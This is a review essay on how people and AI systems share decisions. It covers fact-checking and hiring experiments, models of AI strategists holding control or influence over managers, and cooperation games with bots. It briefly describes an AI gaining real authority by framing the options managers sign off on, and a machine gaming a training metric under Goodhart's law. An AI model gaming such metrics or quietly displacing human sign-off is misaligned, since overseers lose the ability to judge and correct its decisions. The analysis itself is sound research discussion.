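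Suppose a machine states a probability *x* that a claim is true. Its probabilities are calibrated, so of the claims to which it gives 80%, 80% are true. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of claims that people classify correctly when they see *x*. If the machine decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The rule is then simple:

the machine should decide if max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*), and otherwise a person should.

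Suppose a machine reports 80% confidence in certain claims and, on its own, is right about them 80% of the time. If people who see that figure are right about such claims only 75% of the time, the machine should decide.

What to tell people about the remaining claims depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose the machine gives 40% to one claim and 60% to another. It can show both figures, or it can show 50% for each. Exact figures are better if the average of *V*(0.4) and *V*(0.6) is higher than *V*(0.5), which is true for any curve that bends upwards (a convex one). If confident figures made people lazy enough, the curve could bend the other way, and showing the average would be better. The same worry led Athey and colleagues to consider deliberately weaker machines.

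Economists call *V* a sufficient statistic because it contains everything the designer needs to know about people. People may be biased, careless or badly informed, but all that matters is how often they end up right. The method assumes that their accuracy depends on *x* alone, which is false if, for example, the claims that are easy for the machine are also easy for people.

To estimate the curve, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 Americans to check 30 statements each, drawn from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants saw the probability that each statement was true, as estimated by GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024. They could search the web, but the AI could not. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer as well as a chance to win $20. When the AI's probability was 50%, participants got 62% of the statements right, while the AI could only have guessed. When it was below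 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI.

The researchers used this curve to predict how other arrangements would perform, and then tested the predictions on new participants.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People who see every AI probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.8% | 74.7% |
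| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. The last arrangement was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, so the two do complement each other here. But nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between them. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements left to them added 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Showing the probabilities did help when people had to make every decision, and a version with only three levels, like a traffic light, worked just as well.

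The predictions were off by 1.6 points at most. The largest error was for people without AI, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were slightly easier for people too. The best arrangement also took only about 20 seconds of human time per statement, averaged over all statements, compared with 45 seconds when people checked everything with the AI's help.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if people reported their opinions to the AI, and it combined them with its own predictions in the best possible way, accuracy would be 75.3%, barely above the 74.9% that the simple division achieved.

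### Overconfidence and effort among the fact-checkers

Like the radiologists, the fact-checkers gave the AI too little influence, but apparently for a different reason. In the model used for the radiologists, they gave the AI's probabilities nearly the right weight (about 0.8) and their own information far too much (about 1.6). They were wrong on 29% of the statements they called definitely false and on 16% of those they called definitely true.

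Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting the neglect of the AI. An employer would therefore gain little from persuading such people that the AI is reliable. Showing them how often they are wrong when they feel certain looks more promising, though the experiment didn't test that.

The researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This explanation fits the two sets of weights but fits the radiologists' own answers less well, because only 16% of those surveyed after the experiment thought the AI was inaccurate. Their problem may have been less distrust than not knowing how much a given probability should change their judgment. The two experiments also used different tasks and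 different AIs, so they can't show that professional experience caused the difference in weights.

Participants also put in less effort. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a 100% probability that it was true than when it gave 50%. Across all statements, seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the share for which they consulted outside sources from 69% to 63%. That drop was smaller than the difference in time between Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the better AI and those with the weaker one. Participants' own judgment, without the AI's input, became modestly less accurate, mainly on statements that the AI rated as probably false, where it was right 2.7 percentage points less often. The lost effort was therefore too small to justify hiding the AI's probabilities, although the result may differ where checking is more tiring or mistakes are harder to see.

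The curve can also be used to estimate the effect of a newer AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly by itself with web access. The best division of statements between people and Sol would leave 13.9% to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probabilities, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

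The estimate may overstate even this small human contribution. It assumes that people would do as well on the statements Sol is uncertain about as they did on those GPT-4o was uncertain about. Participants with a search engine could often resolve GPT-4o's uncertainty because it couldn't look anything up, whereas Sol had already searched the web. Some of Sol's remaining errors are also errors in the database. When the researchers examined 20 cases in which Sol disagreed with the official answer, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

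### Accepting wrong answers

The fact-checkers and radiologists gave machines too little weight on average. People can also give them too much, especially when a machine offers a finished answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call one form of this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or deliberation.

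Three experiments with 1,372 people used puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. A typical puzzle says that five machines take five minutes to make five parts, and asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. Participants could consult an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after mistakes. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback improved accuracy, but it still depended on whether the assistant was right. People who trusted AI more were more susceptible to its influence, and Dolan (2026) emphasises this result in *High trust in AI leaves individuals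 vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*.

At these rates, consulting the assistant would still improve accuracy on average if it was right more than 37.5% of the time. Participants had good reason to expect much better, because an ordinary chatbot usually solves such puzzles and nobody had warned them that this one was set up to make mistakes. "Surrender" therefore seems too harsh a word for some of their behaviour. Their reliance on the assistant is still worrying, because these answers are easy to check. Briefly considering how long one machine takes to make one part would have exposed the error.

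Shaw and Nave describe AI as a "System 3", alongside fast, intuitive System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider it as influential in today's decisions as the other two. The experiments are good evidence that people adopt an AI's answers, right or wrong, but they don't establish that this is a new kind of thinking, since people also copy answers from a confident colleague.

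Wrong advice can also do harm in more serious work. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten past patients and recognize who was heading for an emergency. They tested three kinds of AI support, including combinations of predictions and explanations. With every kind, participants did better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate and worse when the predictions were most misleading. Almost all participants were still in training, so the experiment is weaker evidence about experienced nurses.

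If an AI tool is usually right, a hospital trial on typical patients may show a sizeable average gain but include hardly any of the cases in which the tool does harm. Morey and colleagues therefore recommend testing people and AI together on cases that the AI handles well, moderately and badly.

### Rejecting right ones

Hiring provides one of the clearest examples of people wasting good advice. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2024), in *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence*, set out the plan for a field experiment with Lead for Ghana, a charity that recruits teachers. Applicants answer six open questions, and evaluators normally score each answer from 1 to 6. Those who average at least 3 go on to in-depth interviews. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same scoring criteria and randomly assigned applications to four groups:

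- evaluators without AI
- evaluators who saw the AI's scores
- evaluators who saw its scores and its reasons
- the AI alone.

Evaluators with AI help first entered their own scores, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. The charity's staff did not know which group an application belonged to, so they could not favour the applicants people had picked.

Awuah and colleagues (2026) found that letting an AI screen candidates alone raised later hiring success by 11 percentage points, or 73%, compared with evaluators alone, which implies a rise from about 15% to 26%. Giving evaluators the AI's help improved neither their results nor their productivity. The evaluators systematically disregarded its recommendations because they thought it couldn't tell good signs of a future teacher from bad ones.

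Judged only by hiring success, the evaluators were wrong about the AI. The planned measure of applicant quality came from the charity's interviews rather than later teaching performance, so the AI may have predicted very well whom the interviewers would like while learning little about teaching. The procedure may also have discouraged evaluators from revising their scores, because the AI contradicted them just after they had committed to a score.

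An AI can help recruiters without their having to accept its verdict on something they have just judged themselves. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job either to ordinary résumé screening or to a process that began with a structured video interview led by an AI. Applicants who came through the AI interview did better in the later interview with a person than those who came through résumé screening. The AI interview produced new information about the applicants, whereas GPT-4 in the Ghana study reread the same six answers.

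People sometimes use a machine's advice selectively and well. The loan evaluators studied by Wang and colleagues did so when they had plenty of information about the case, like the doctor with an informative medical history. But the puzzle-solvers also had everything they needed, so people don't always check advice even when they can.

### Teams with an AI member

Adding more people doesn't reliably solve these problems. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared groups and individuals who used an AI to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but they were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation. Discussion might expose a machine's mistake if one member has noticed it, but it can also make the machine's answer the easiest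 one to agree on.

A machine can also disrupt how people work together. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski replaced a human member of some teams with an automated player in a cooperative video game. The teams performed worse and had more trouble coordinating, especially if their members were less skilled. Players have to anticipate what a teammate will do next, so the automated player's effect on the team depends on more than its own skill.

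The results are more encouraging when a team has to come up with something new. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025), 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI produced solutions that were 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 better, and pairs with AI 0.39 better. On average, a colleague added very little once someone had the AI, but pairs with AI were the most likely to produce solutions that ranked in the top tenth. A company that needs one excellent idea may therefore still want pairs with AI, while one that needs many decent ideas could let people work separately with AI.

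## What changes when a machine sets the strategy

The Procter & Gamble professionals only had to propose products. A company that goes ahead with a product also has to hire people, equip a factory and book advertising before anyone knows whether the product will sell. A strategist, human or machine, has to choose and announce the few decisions that everyone else will plan around.

People risk more when they follow a machine's strategy than when they follow its predictions. If a recruiter accepts the software's rating of an applicant who turns out badly, she has made one poor hire and can be warier of the next rating. If the software's strategy is to stop hiring experienced engineers and train graduates instead, the head of training has to spend two years building courses, and the recruiter has to turn away engineers who will go to competitors. By the time anyone can tell whether the plan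 was right, neither can undo these steps. They also depend on each other, because the courses for graduates are useless if the recruiter keeps hiring experienced engineers.

### The few choices that guide the rest

Van den Steen (2013), in *A Formal Theory of Strategy*, defined strategy by what it does, whereas most definitions describe what it looks like. He defined it as the smallest set of core choices that best guides all the others. The wording in the version published in 2017 under the same title is "guide (or force)". A strategy is then a plan without the parts that staff can work out for themselves. "We train graduates" may be enough, since the recruiter and the head of training can derive many of their own decisions from it. "Maximize shareholder value" gives staff no guidance because they already knew it.

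In a companion paper, *Strategy and the Strategist* (2013), Van den Steen asks why it matters who the strategist is. He argues that people can have the same information and still disagree, so a company can't expect every clever analyst to recommend the same strategy. For example, two people may read the same economic indicators and recommend opposite policies because they interpret the indicators differently. In his model, each thinks the other has misread the evidence, so discussion doesn't bring them closer.

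Economists call this differing priors. Van den Steen concedes that the assumption is not fully mainstream in economics, but it suits decisions that are too unusual for statistics to settle, such as which technology to back, where people can often find out who was right only by waiting.

Disagreement of this kind can make a plan useless even to people who like it. Suppose the recruiter chooses what kind of people to hire and the head of training chooses which courses to build. Both have many options, and exactly one set of courses suits each kind of recruit. The company gains 1 if the hiring choice is right in itself, 1 if the training choice is right in itself, and another 1 if the two fit together. Each person is right 60% of the time, and neither can see the other's choice.

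Without a plan, the recruiter and the head of training each pick what they think best. Their choices almost never fit together, and the company can expect 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. A strategist who is no better than the recruiter at judging hiring then announces what kind of people to hire. The head of training can give up his favourite courses, worth 0.6, and build ones that fit the plan, worth 1 if the recruiter follows it. He will switch only if he thinks the recruiter is more than 60% likely to do so.

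| Chance that the recruiter carries out the plan | Courses the head of training builds | Company's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | His favourites | 1.2 |
| 50% | His favourites | 1.2 |
| 90% | Those that fit the plan | 1.5 |
| 100%, because the strategist decides on hiring | Those that fit the plan | 1.6 |

The plan can add 0.4 even if it contains no better judgment than the company already had, because the whole gain comes from people being able to plan around one another. At 50% it adds nothing, even if the head of training thinks highly of it, because he doubts that the recruiter will follow it.

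Van den Steen concludes that chief executives should be closely involved in making strategy because they control important decisions and can commit to them. An outside consultant can't do either, so she may deliberately propose a plan she considers second-best because fewer people will object to it. A machine that only gives advice is in the same position. Van den Steen finds that a strategist needs to control only the decisions that are both strategic and controversial, so the machine wouldn't need authority over everything to avoid this problem.

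### Control and influence in Gans's model

*AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) applies this theory to machines. Joshua Gans, who also co-wrote the model of effort and antagonistic AI, calls the paper a thought experiment about an AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

The model describes a strategist mainly by two probabilities. *Confidence*, ν (nu), is the probability that a judgment about a decision is right. The strategist has confidence ν<sub>S</sub>, and the manager who would otherwise decide, whom Gans calls the participant, has confidence ν<sub>P</sub>. *Agreement*, ρ (rho), is the probability that the manager follows the choice the strategist announces.

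A strategist with *control* has decision authority, so its choice takes effect. A strategist with *influence* can only announce a choice, and the manager decides. The probability that the decision is right is then

with control: ν<sub>S</sub>

with influence: ρν<sub>S</sub> + (1 − ρ)ν<sub>P</sub>

so control adds (1 − ρ)(ν<sub>S</sub> − ν<sub>P</sub>).

Suppose the strategist is right 80% of the time and the manager 60%. If the manager follows half of the strategist's advice, decisions are right 70% of the time, and giving the strategist control would add 10 percentage points. If she follows 90% of it, decisions are right 78% of the time, and control would add only 2 points. A company whose managers nearly always accept a machine's advice therefore gains little from letting the machine overrule them. In the abstract of a later version, which reduces the model from three decisions to two,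 Gans writes that "credibility substitutes for control".

Gans expects managers to accept an AI's advice most readily where data are plentiful, because they can see evidence that its recommendations work. The AI would then need authority least where its analysis is strongest, which Gans calls the "control paradox". His example is a manufacturer that has to organize its supply chain and decide whether to enter a new market. The confidence and agreement figures below are his, and the last two columns are calculated from them using the formula.

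| Decision and strategist | ν<sub>S</sub> | ν<sub>P</sub> | ρ | Right with influence | Right with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain, AI | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.885 | 0.90 |
| Supply chain, human | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.765 | 0.75 |
| New market, AI | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| New market, human | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Authority adds 0.015 to the AI's results on the supply chain and 0.06 on the new market. But a human strategist who only gave advice would make the right decision about which markets to enter 76% of the time, compared with 70% for an AI in full control, so the larger gain does not justify giving that decision to the AI. The value of control measures how much a particular strategist gains from having authority, which can be a lot even when another strategist would do better.

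Gans suggests that giving an AI control matters most when the amount of data is moderate. With very little data, the AI has nothing to add, and with a great deal, managers follow it anyway. For cases in between, he recommends giving the AI authority under human oversight and relying more on influence as people become more willing to follow its advice.

His strategist can also create value by coordinating decisions. In one of his examples, a retail chain chooses its markets, store formats and products. A strategist who knows less about store formats than the manager in charge of them can still help by making the formats suit the markets. An AI might be especially useful here because it could explain the same plan to every regional manager at once, whereas a human chief executive's explanation reaches most of them through several layers of management.

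The 2025 version probably understates this benefit because it assumes that managers who want their decisions to fit together can arrange this without a strategist, which the recruiter and the head of training couldn't do.

### What agreement means

The 2025 version defines ρ in one passage as the probability that the manager's judgment already coincides with the strategist's, and in another as the probability that she follows the strategist's advice. The formula works only with the second definition. Advice the manager already agrees with doesn't change her choice, so under the first definition she would still be right 60% of the time however often they agreed, and control would add 0.20 whether ρ was 0.5 or 0.9.

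Some of the numbers are also impossible under the first meaning. If the strategist and the manager make the same judgment on 90 out of 100 decisions, the strategist can be right on at most 10 more than the manager, so they can't be right on 80 and 60 respectively. A strategist can improve little on the decisions of a manager who already shares its opinions.

The ambiguity also affects Gans's more general results. When the manager follows a recommendation, he values it using her confidence instead of the strategist's. If she would have tried to make the choice that is best on its own anyway, and the fit between decisions doesn't change, the value of control is ν<sub>S</sub> − ν<sub>P</sub> for a decision worth 1, whatever ρ is. For such decisions, credibility reduces the need for authority only through coordination. His conclusion still holds in the simple formula and the hiring example, because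 in both ρ is the chance that someone carries out the plan.

The formula also assumes that managers follow advice at random, as the recruiter in the opening example did in 20 cases. Under that assumption, if the strategist is the better judge, influence can never do better than control. But suppose the strategist's and the manager's mistakes are independent, and that out of 100 decisions, both are right on 48, only the strategist on 32 and only the manager on 12. A manager who could recognize those 12 and followed the strategist on the rest would get 92 right, compared with 80 under control. A company deciding whether to give a machine authority therefore needs to know both how much advice its managers reject and which advice they reject.

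The model does not include effort. In it, a manager's confidence is fixed, although she might study a question less closely once she expects to follow the machine. Disagreement could also make her work harder. In the antagonistic AI model, a worker who disliked the machine's choice searched harder for an alternative if she had the authority to use it. In Gans's later model, disagreement is only an obstacle and a reason to give the machine control.

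The two models can therefore lead to opposite recommendations about the same manager. Take the manager who follows half of the strategist's advice. If her dislike of its plans makes her investigate until her own decisions are right 90% of the time, influence produces the right decision 85% of the time and control only 80%. If she loses interest and her own decisions are right only 40% of the time, influence produces the right decision only 60% of the time, and the company should give the strategist control.

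According to the abstract of the revised version, transparent AIs can lead through influence, while opaque ones need formal control to make use of their expertise. An explanation should help if the manager rejects a plan because she doesn't know the reasons for it. If she has the same information but interprets it differently, as in Van den Steen's theory, an explanation will show her exactly which step she disagrees with, but it may not help.

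An AI's influence can also go beyond advice. Where data are plentiful, Gans would let the AI lead through influence while people keep formal control for accountability. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. It argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still have to sign off. A manager who nearly always picks the first of three plans written by a machine has little effect on the strategy, even though she holds formal authority and will probably get the blame.

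### Whether machines are weak at judgment

The rows about the new market assume that an AI judges unfamiliar situations worse than a human strategist does. Gans acknowledges that the contrast between analytical machines and intuitive people "lacks foundation" and extrapolates from stereotypes. The formula works just as well with the AI's and the human's numbers swapped, so the advice to leave judgment to people depends on whether the stereotype is true.

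Strategy scholars disagree about what changes when a machine sets the strategy. Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026) present their positions in a series of short essays in Strategy Science, following a conference in Utah in August 2025.

Teppo Felin argues that AI cannot do strategy, because it learns from the past and from averages, while strategy requires new theories about a future that no data describe. He imagines a language model trained on everything scientists had written by 1633, which would answer that Galileo was wrong to claim the Earth goes round the Sun. He is probably right about a model that summarizes prevailing opinion, but most scholars of 1633 would have given the same answer.

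Felipe Csaszar answers that people also learn only from the past, and that a machine needn't think as people do to get good results, just as a dishwasher needn't wash plates by hand. By late 2026, AI systems had proved long-open conjectures in mathematics, so the broad claim that they can only repackage their training data no longer holds. But people can check a proof soon after it appears, while a company has to wait years to learn whether it was right to enter a market. Csaszar's answer depends on this difference, because he thinks AI can do strategy if researchers find ways to score strategic decisions, so that machines can learn from the scores as they learned chess from wins and losses.

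Felin has better evidence in a study by Bonelli, which found that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning tools invested more in companies resembling past successes and less in the unusual ones that occasionally became huge successes. These were predictive tools, so the study is weak evidence about newer systems that can search and reason. Felin also cites a finding by Gius that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a startup's success. If the same is true of strategies, a machine that has to persuade everyone will tend to get uncontroversial, less valuable ones adopted.

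Jessica Hullman expects people to stay involved even if machines get better at reasoning, because companies often discover what they want while they are making a strategy. The recruiter's employer might realize, after seeing what it costs to train graduates, that it cares more about keeping staff than about growing quickly. Somebody has to check that the machine's plan still reflects such goals. Hullman also considers current systems unreliable and less original than people, but those objections depend on which systems researchers tested.

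Mari Sako separates whether AI can do strategy from whether it should. She thinks framing the problem remains a human task, and that many strategic tasks are hard for AI to learn because no simple rule links an action to its result. She wants scholars to ask whether full automation would be desirable even if machines overcame this difficulty. She doubts many people would find it morally repugnant, so principled resistance may be weaker in strategy than in hiring or medicine.

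Karim Lakhani argues that AI should be compared with human experts rather than with an ideal strategist, since executives mostly rely on rough judgments and incomplete information. Experts make many mistakes. In one study he cites, experienced dentists missed about 49% of the dental problems they were looking for.

Direct tests of machine judgment have had mixed results. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that leading models in simulated nuclear crises reasoned explicitly about whether opponents would believe their threats. Allen and McDonald tested language models in business simulations with delayed feedback and irreversible moves. They found impressive gains overall, but the most advanced models had become worse at managing uncertainty. The models they tested couldn't act as agents, and the simulations lacked real competition between several players, so the result may not apply to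 the systems companies were using by the end of 2026.

### The delegation ladder

A company can use AI without settling this debate. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), which introduces the Strategy Science special issue containing these essays, proposes a "delegation ladder" with four tiers of autonomy.

| Tier | Comparable job | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational support | Analyst | Gathers and summarizes information |
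| 2. Tactical recommender | Associate | Proposes options for a problem that people have defined |
| 3. Bounded operator | Unit manager | Makes recurring decisions within fixed limits |
| 4. Strategic executive | Chief executive | Proposes or carries out major commitments, such as mergers |

Four conditions determine how high in a company an AI can make decisions. The company must be able to score the AI's decisions credibly and often, limit or reverse the damage from its mistakes, state what a good result is, and assign responsibility for what the AI does.

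Adjusting prices in response to competitors can meet all four. Sales figures arrive daily, the company can cap each change, profit is a reasonable goal, and a named manager can audit the system. The plan to train graduates meets none of them easily. Its results take years, and the engineers the company turned away won't come back. Its aims are also hard to score. If the company counted only how many graduates it trained, the machine could score well by recommending people who leave as soon as the course ends. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

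The delegation ladder is about how well a machine performs, however it reasons. *Can AI Do Strategy?* has a separate "causal ladder" for the kinds of reasoning that strategic tasks require, from extending a trend to inventing a new business model. A machine could move up the delegation ladder without reasoning as a human strategist would. It could also reason brilliantly and stay at the bottom because nobody could verify its results.

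The essay makes a proposal about what companies will do but doesn't test it on company data. The four conditions are sensible reasons to delegate, but people don't always act on such reasons. In the experiments by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, participants kept too many decisions even when they knew that the AI performed better. Competition may overcome some of this reluctance. In the essay's example of algorithmic trading, decision rights moved to machines rather quickly once a trusted measure showed that the machines did better. A manager who likes making decisions can keep making them for longer if no competitor is taking her customers.

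### Trust through agreement or through results

In Gans's model, a machine can lead without authority once managers follow its advice, whereas on the delegation ladder it gains authority once its results have passed a test. Good results can meet both conditions, since they are also one way to persuade managers. In a magazine article based on the paper, Gans therefore recommends keeping records of an AI's successes and failures.

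For strategy, though, a convincing record takes a long time to build. Suppose a company thinks a machine gets either 80% or 60% of major decisions right, and considers the two rates equally likely. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and each failure halves them. After ten decisions, eight of them right, the company should be only 71% sure that the machine's rate is 80%. After 30 decisions with the same success rate, it should be 94% sure. At one such decision a year, that would take three decades. This is why the special issue's contributors want benchmarks and simulations, which can supply evidence sooner, although a machine may do well in a simulation and badly in a real market.

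When a machine sets the strategy, people can agree on a plan much faster, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the plan is good. In *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo et al., 2026), 976 managers worked on a strategic problem alone, with the general-purpose model GPT-4o, or with Aristotle, a system built to guide them through a theory of how their plan would create value. Both AIs made managers more confident. GPT-4o modestly improved expert ratings of their work, but Aristotle didn't on average. With Aristotle, experienced managers produced better work without becoming overconfident, while highly educated managers became more confident without producing better work.

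James Evans, another of the essayists, warns against machines that present a single polished recommendation. In experiments he describes, people who received one felt confident but were poor at telling true information from false. People did much better but felt less confident when the AI was biased towards or against their initial position. When AIs with opposing biases argued in front of them, they also did better and felt better calibrated. An AI that gets managers to agree quickly may therefore remove the doubts that would have exposed a bad plan.

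*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) models an industry in which every company delegates strategy to AI. The machines learn quickly at first, but their interaction can settle into a pattern in which innovation stops. Good results could then be misleading, because each company's AI could do well against its rivals while all of them missed a better strategy.

The two approaches differ most over a machine with no track record. Gans would sometimes give it authority early, so that doubtful managers can see what it can do. Under the delegation ladder, it would stay in an advisory role until it had passed some test. Gans's advice makes sense if the company already knows that the machine is better than its managers, as his formula assumes. If the machine's accuracy is equally likely to be 80% or 40%, giving it authority over a manager who is right 60% of the time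 gains nothing on average, and the manager's doubts are reasonable.

Once a machine has a good record, the recommendations reverse. Under the ladder, it would get more authority, while Gans's model implies that it needs less, because managers follow it anyway. His magazine article also allows for people who supervise an AI closely at first and delegate more as trust builds. Both recommendations can be right, since authority may become safer to grant just as it becomes less necessary. The choice then depends largely on the cost of keeping a person in the decision, which Gans's formula leaves out. Approving a plan to train graduates takes a few meetings in a process that lasts years. But if prices have to change every few minutes, the delay from waiting for a manager's approval could outweigh the benefit of her occasional corrections.

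## How people respond to machines that make strategic choices

When a machine bargains, cooperates or competes, its results depend on other people's choices, and people may choose differently because they know they are dealing with a machine. A company that lets a machine set its prices or training plans, for example, still depends on how competitors, customers and staff respond. By contrast, a forecast of a student's exam result is right or wrong whatever its reader does.

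Economists study strategic choices with simple games played for money. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In a trust game, the first player can take a small payment or let the second player decide, which increases the total payout. The second player can then share the larger sum or keep it.

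### Bots that cooperate well until people recognize them

*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) describes S#, an algorithm that cooperated with people about as well as people cooperate with each other. It was built for games that the same two players repeat many times. S# has a set of ready-made strategies and a target for what it should earn per round. It picks a strategy that could reach the target and, if possible, fits its partner's last proposal. It adjusts the target as results come in. It can also send messages from a fixed list that includes praise and threats.

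In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games on computers, including the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was human. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did. People abandoned successful cooperation more often than S# did, and nearly always lost money by doing so. Many also broke their promises.

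In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with another person or with a version of the algorithm that sent no messages. The researchers told about half the players the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite. People cooperated slightly more with the bot (46%) than with other people (41%), but believing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the bot's advantage.

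Believing that a partner was a bot made no clear difference in the first round. By the second and third rounds, people cooperated less with a supposed bot regardless of its earlier moves, and 50 rounds of experience didn't remove this prejudice. Telling another 190 players that people do better when they treat the bot like a human didn't help either. The bot also adapted to its partners by lowering its estimate of what it would earn, especially with people who knew it was a bot, and this made it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation.

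### Expecting kindness without returning it

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they feel free to take advantage of it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments to tell these explanations apart. In the first, 403 people played a trust game for points worth two cents each. If the first player stopped the game, both players got 30 points. Otherwise, the second player chose either 70 points for each of them or 100 for herself and none for the first player. The AI copied how people had played earlier, and participants knew that its developers meant it to reason much like a human.

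| | Partner is human | Partner is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| First players who handed over the decision | 74% | 78% |
| Second players who expected their partner to hand it over | 79% | 83% |
| Second players who then shared | 75% | 34% |

This is a failure of reciprocity, the willingness to return a favour even when it means giving something up, rather than a failure of trust. Only the first player takes a risk by trusting her partner, and first players did so as readily with the AI as with a person. The second player already knows that her partner has cooperated, so she decides only whether to give up 30 points in return. Proof that the AI is reliable would not change her mind, since she already expected it to cooperate.

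A prisoner's dilemma with 201 people gave a similar result. Among those who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. Karpus and colleagues also designed a game in which one player can be kind only by taking a risk with no possible gain for herself. Of the people who received this kindness, 43% repaid a human and 22% repaid an AI. Those who exploited an AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

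A wish to beat the machine could also explain these results, so the researchers tried a game called the stag hunt. Two players who cooperate get 100 points each, while a player who defects gets 50 for certain. A person who defects against a cooperative AI finishes ahead of it but gets 50 points fewer than if she had cooperated. 80% of people cooperated with an AI and 86% with a human, a gap that could be due to chance. Most people apparently exploit a machine to gain more for themselves, rather than just to beat it.

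An AI has no use for money, so keeping the 100 points may seem harmless. In a later trust game, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it. An institution is a rather distant victim, though, and the result might be different if the loss fell on a particular person. March's survey of more than 90 experiments, cited in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, also found that people tend to act more selfishly when computer players are present and can often exploit them.

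### When a machine plays for someone else

A machine that negotiates or cooperates usually does so for somebody. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. Their study included 3,552 people, of whom 2,905 played two-player games and 647 judged the decisions afterwards. An early version of ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the players, but people always received the money.

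The five games were the three already described, an ultimatum game and a coordination game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide ten units of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In the coordination game, two players earn more if they pick the same planet from a list of five. The table compares people's choices when they knew the other person was deciding with their choices when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for that person.

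| | Person decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the other side with money | 74% | 62% |
| Return after being trusted, out of 6 units | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 units | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Pick the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

People therefore trusted ChatGPT less, whereas Karpus's participants trusted their AI as much as a human. Dvorak and colleagues also found no clear sign that weaker reciprocity explained the lower earnings. The descriptions of the two AIs may partly explain this disagreement, because Karpus's participants had read that theirs was meant to reason like a human. In the stag hunt, the gap was six percentage points in both studies, but it was statistically significant only in the larger one.

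Second players in the trust game returned 8% less when ChatGPT had trusted them. The drop was much larger in Karpus's trust game, where the share who returned the favour fell by more than half. People may keep less for themselves when the loss falls on another participant, although the games also differed in other ways. Second players could return any amount in the ChatGPT game but had to share or keep everything in Karpus's.

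Participants never saw how ChatGPT had played, so they reacted to what they imagined it would do. Some of their caution was justified, because in the trust game ChatGPT often trusted others but returned little. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, it always cooperated. Its generosity raised average earnings in most of the games despite people's colder reactions, and much of the gain went to the player without AI help.

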